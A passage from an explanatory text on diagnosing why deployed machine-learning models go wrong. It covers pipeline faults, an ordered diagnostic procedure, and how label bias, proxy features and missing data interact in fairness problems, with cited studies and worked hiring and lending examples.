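| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only for its own cause. When both changes happened together, the service would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

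More listening data would not settle the question, but records of how the software produced that data could. Leest and colleagues list six common pipeline faults and what an engineer can check for each:

| Fault | Example | Revealing record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | More users have no age on file | Blanks counted before the software fills them in |
| Failed join | A user's whole profile is missing | Whether each match succeeded |
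| Old snapshot | Listening totals are a week out of date | Age of the snapshot |
| Event delay | The latest activity is missing | Time of the last event processed |
| Changed mapping | Payment codes turn into the wrong payment types | Original codes, stored beside the results |
| Workflow update | Amounts appear in a different currency unit | Version of the workflow |

With these records, an engineer can reproduce a fault in old data whose outcomes are known. For example, she can blank out the same share of profiles and reweight the old users to match today's, using only features that the fault didn't affect. She then runs the model with and without the fault, and uses the difference to estimate how much a repair would help.

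In a simulated twelve-week run with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. Many profile joins were failing in week 6, but repairing them would have helped little. Correcting the payment codes would have helped the most. In week 12, updating an old activity snapshot would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have caught fewer leavers.

The method failed to predict a sharp drop in week 8, when cancellations nearly doubled for unknown reasons. None of the faults in the main tests came from a real breakdown, and those tests also assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly. The comparison of the two simpler methods doesn't depend on that assumption and is a strong reason to check the pipeline before interpreting any shift in the data.

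### An order of diagnosis

Wang's procedure has no such check, so it could classify a failed join as a change in applicants or a worn-out model. A fuller diagnosis starts with the software. Once the operator is confident that the divergence isn't chance, it can proceed as follows:

1. Check the code and pipeline. An engineer takes a few dozen affected cases, rebuilds their features from the original records, and runs the rules or model on them outside the live system. If the rebuilt features differ from the live ones, the pipeline is at fault. If the features match but the outputs differ, the live code is at fault. With written rules, she also compares the outputs with answers worked out from the policy.
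2. Check the target and labels against an independent measure, such as blood tests for illness. If the predictions match the labels but both depart from the independent measure for the affected group, the fault is in the labels or the target. If a careful person would have recorded the same values, it is in the target.
3. Test whether more data would help. The developer removes half of the affected group's training records and retrains several times. If the group's error rises a lot, it is probably still falling as data grow, and more records are worth buying. If it hardly moves, the developer can collect a new feature for a small sample and see whether that helps.
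4. Change the model. The developer keeps the data fixed and tries another type of model, another loss function, or a version without compression or privacy protection. Any reliable improvement must come from the training choices, since nothing else has changed. If very different models all stop at about the same error, noise is the likelier explanation.
5. Change the threshold. If scores match outcome rates for the group but the decisions are still wrong, the threshold or the staff who apply it are the place to look. The operator can recalculate past decisions at other thresholds without retraining anything. If the scores themselves are wrong for the group, a new threshold may only hide the fault.

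The order matters because each test relies on the earlier ones. A learning curve based on wrong labels shows how quickly a model learns the errors. An operator may have to change the threshold on the first day to limit harm, but should set the final threshold after all other repairs, because they change the scores.

Causes can also interact. Suppose half of a company's applicants are women, and half of each sex would do the job well. Raters wrongly mark 40 per cent of the good women as unsuitable, so the labels say that 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men are good. The model doesn't use sex, but other features may reveal it:

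| | Features reveal sex | Features don't reveal sex |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Women 30%, men 50% | Everyone 40% |
| Correct labels | Everyone 50% | Everyone 50% |

Starting from the top left, correcting the labels or removing the revealing features closes the gap. Only correcting the labels gives the right answer of 50 per cent, because removing the features leaves the prediction for everyone 10 points too low. Adding more data can make predictions less accurate. If the features don't reveal sex and women make up a tenth of the training data, the model predicts 48 per cent for everyone. Adding women's records until there are as many as men's lowers that prediction to 40 per cent.

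In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied such combinations by planting faults in the training data of seven datasets. They removed members of a disadvantaged group, changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable, and made the group easier or harder to infer from other features. They then tested the models on data without the planted faults. Removing group members did less damage than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels combined with features that revealed the group could do much more. The simulated faults were simpler than most real ones, but the result supports checking labels before collecting more data.

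Interaction also makes it hard to say what percentage of a problem each cause accounts for. In the hiring example, the labels account for the whole gap if the company corrects them first, and for none of it if the company removes the revealing features first. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes 79.42 per cent of the bias in a COMPAS model's output to the dataset and 20.58 per cent to the model, but these figures hold only for one regression model and one way of calculating. The article's practical conclusion, that better sampling would not fix the problem, doesn't depend on the exact split.

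Two faults can also mask each other. Suppose a bank's address check rejects everyone from a new housing estate, and its model gives the same people low scores because no past borrower lived there. Repairing either fault alone changes no decisions. An engineer who tries one repair at a time, and undoes it when nothing improves, will wrongly rule out both faults, so she also has to try the repairs together. With three suspected faults there are 2³ = 8 combinations of repairs, which she can usually test on stored applications without affecting any applicant.
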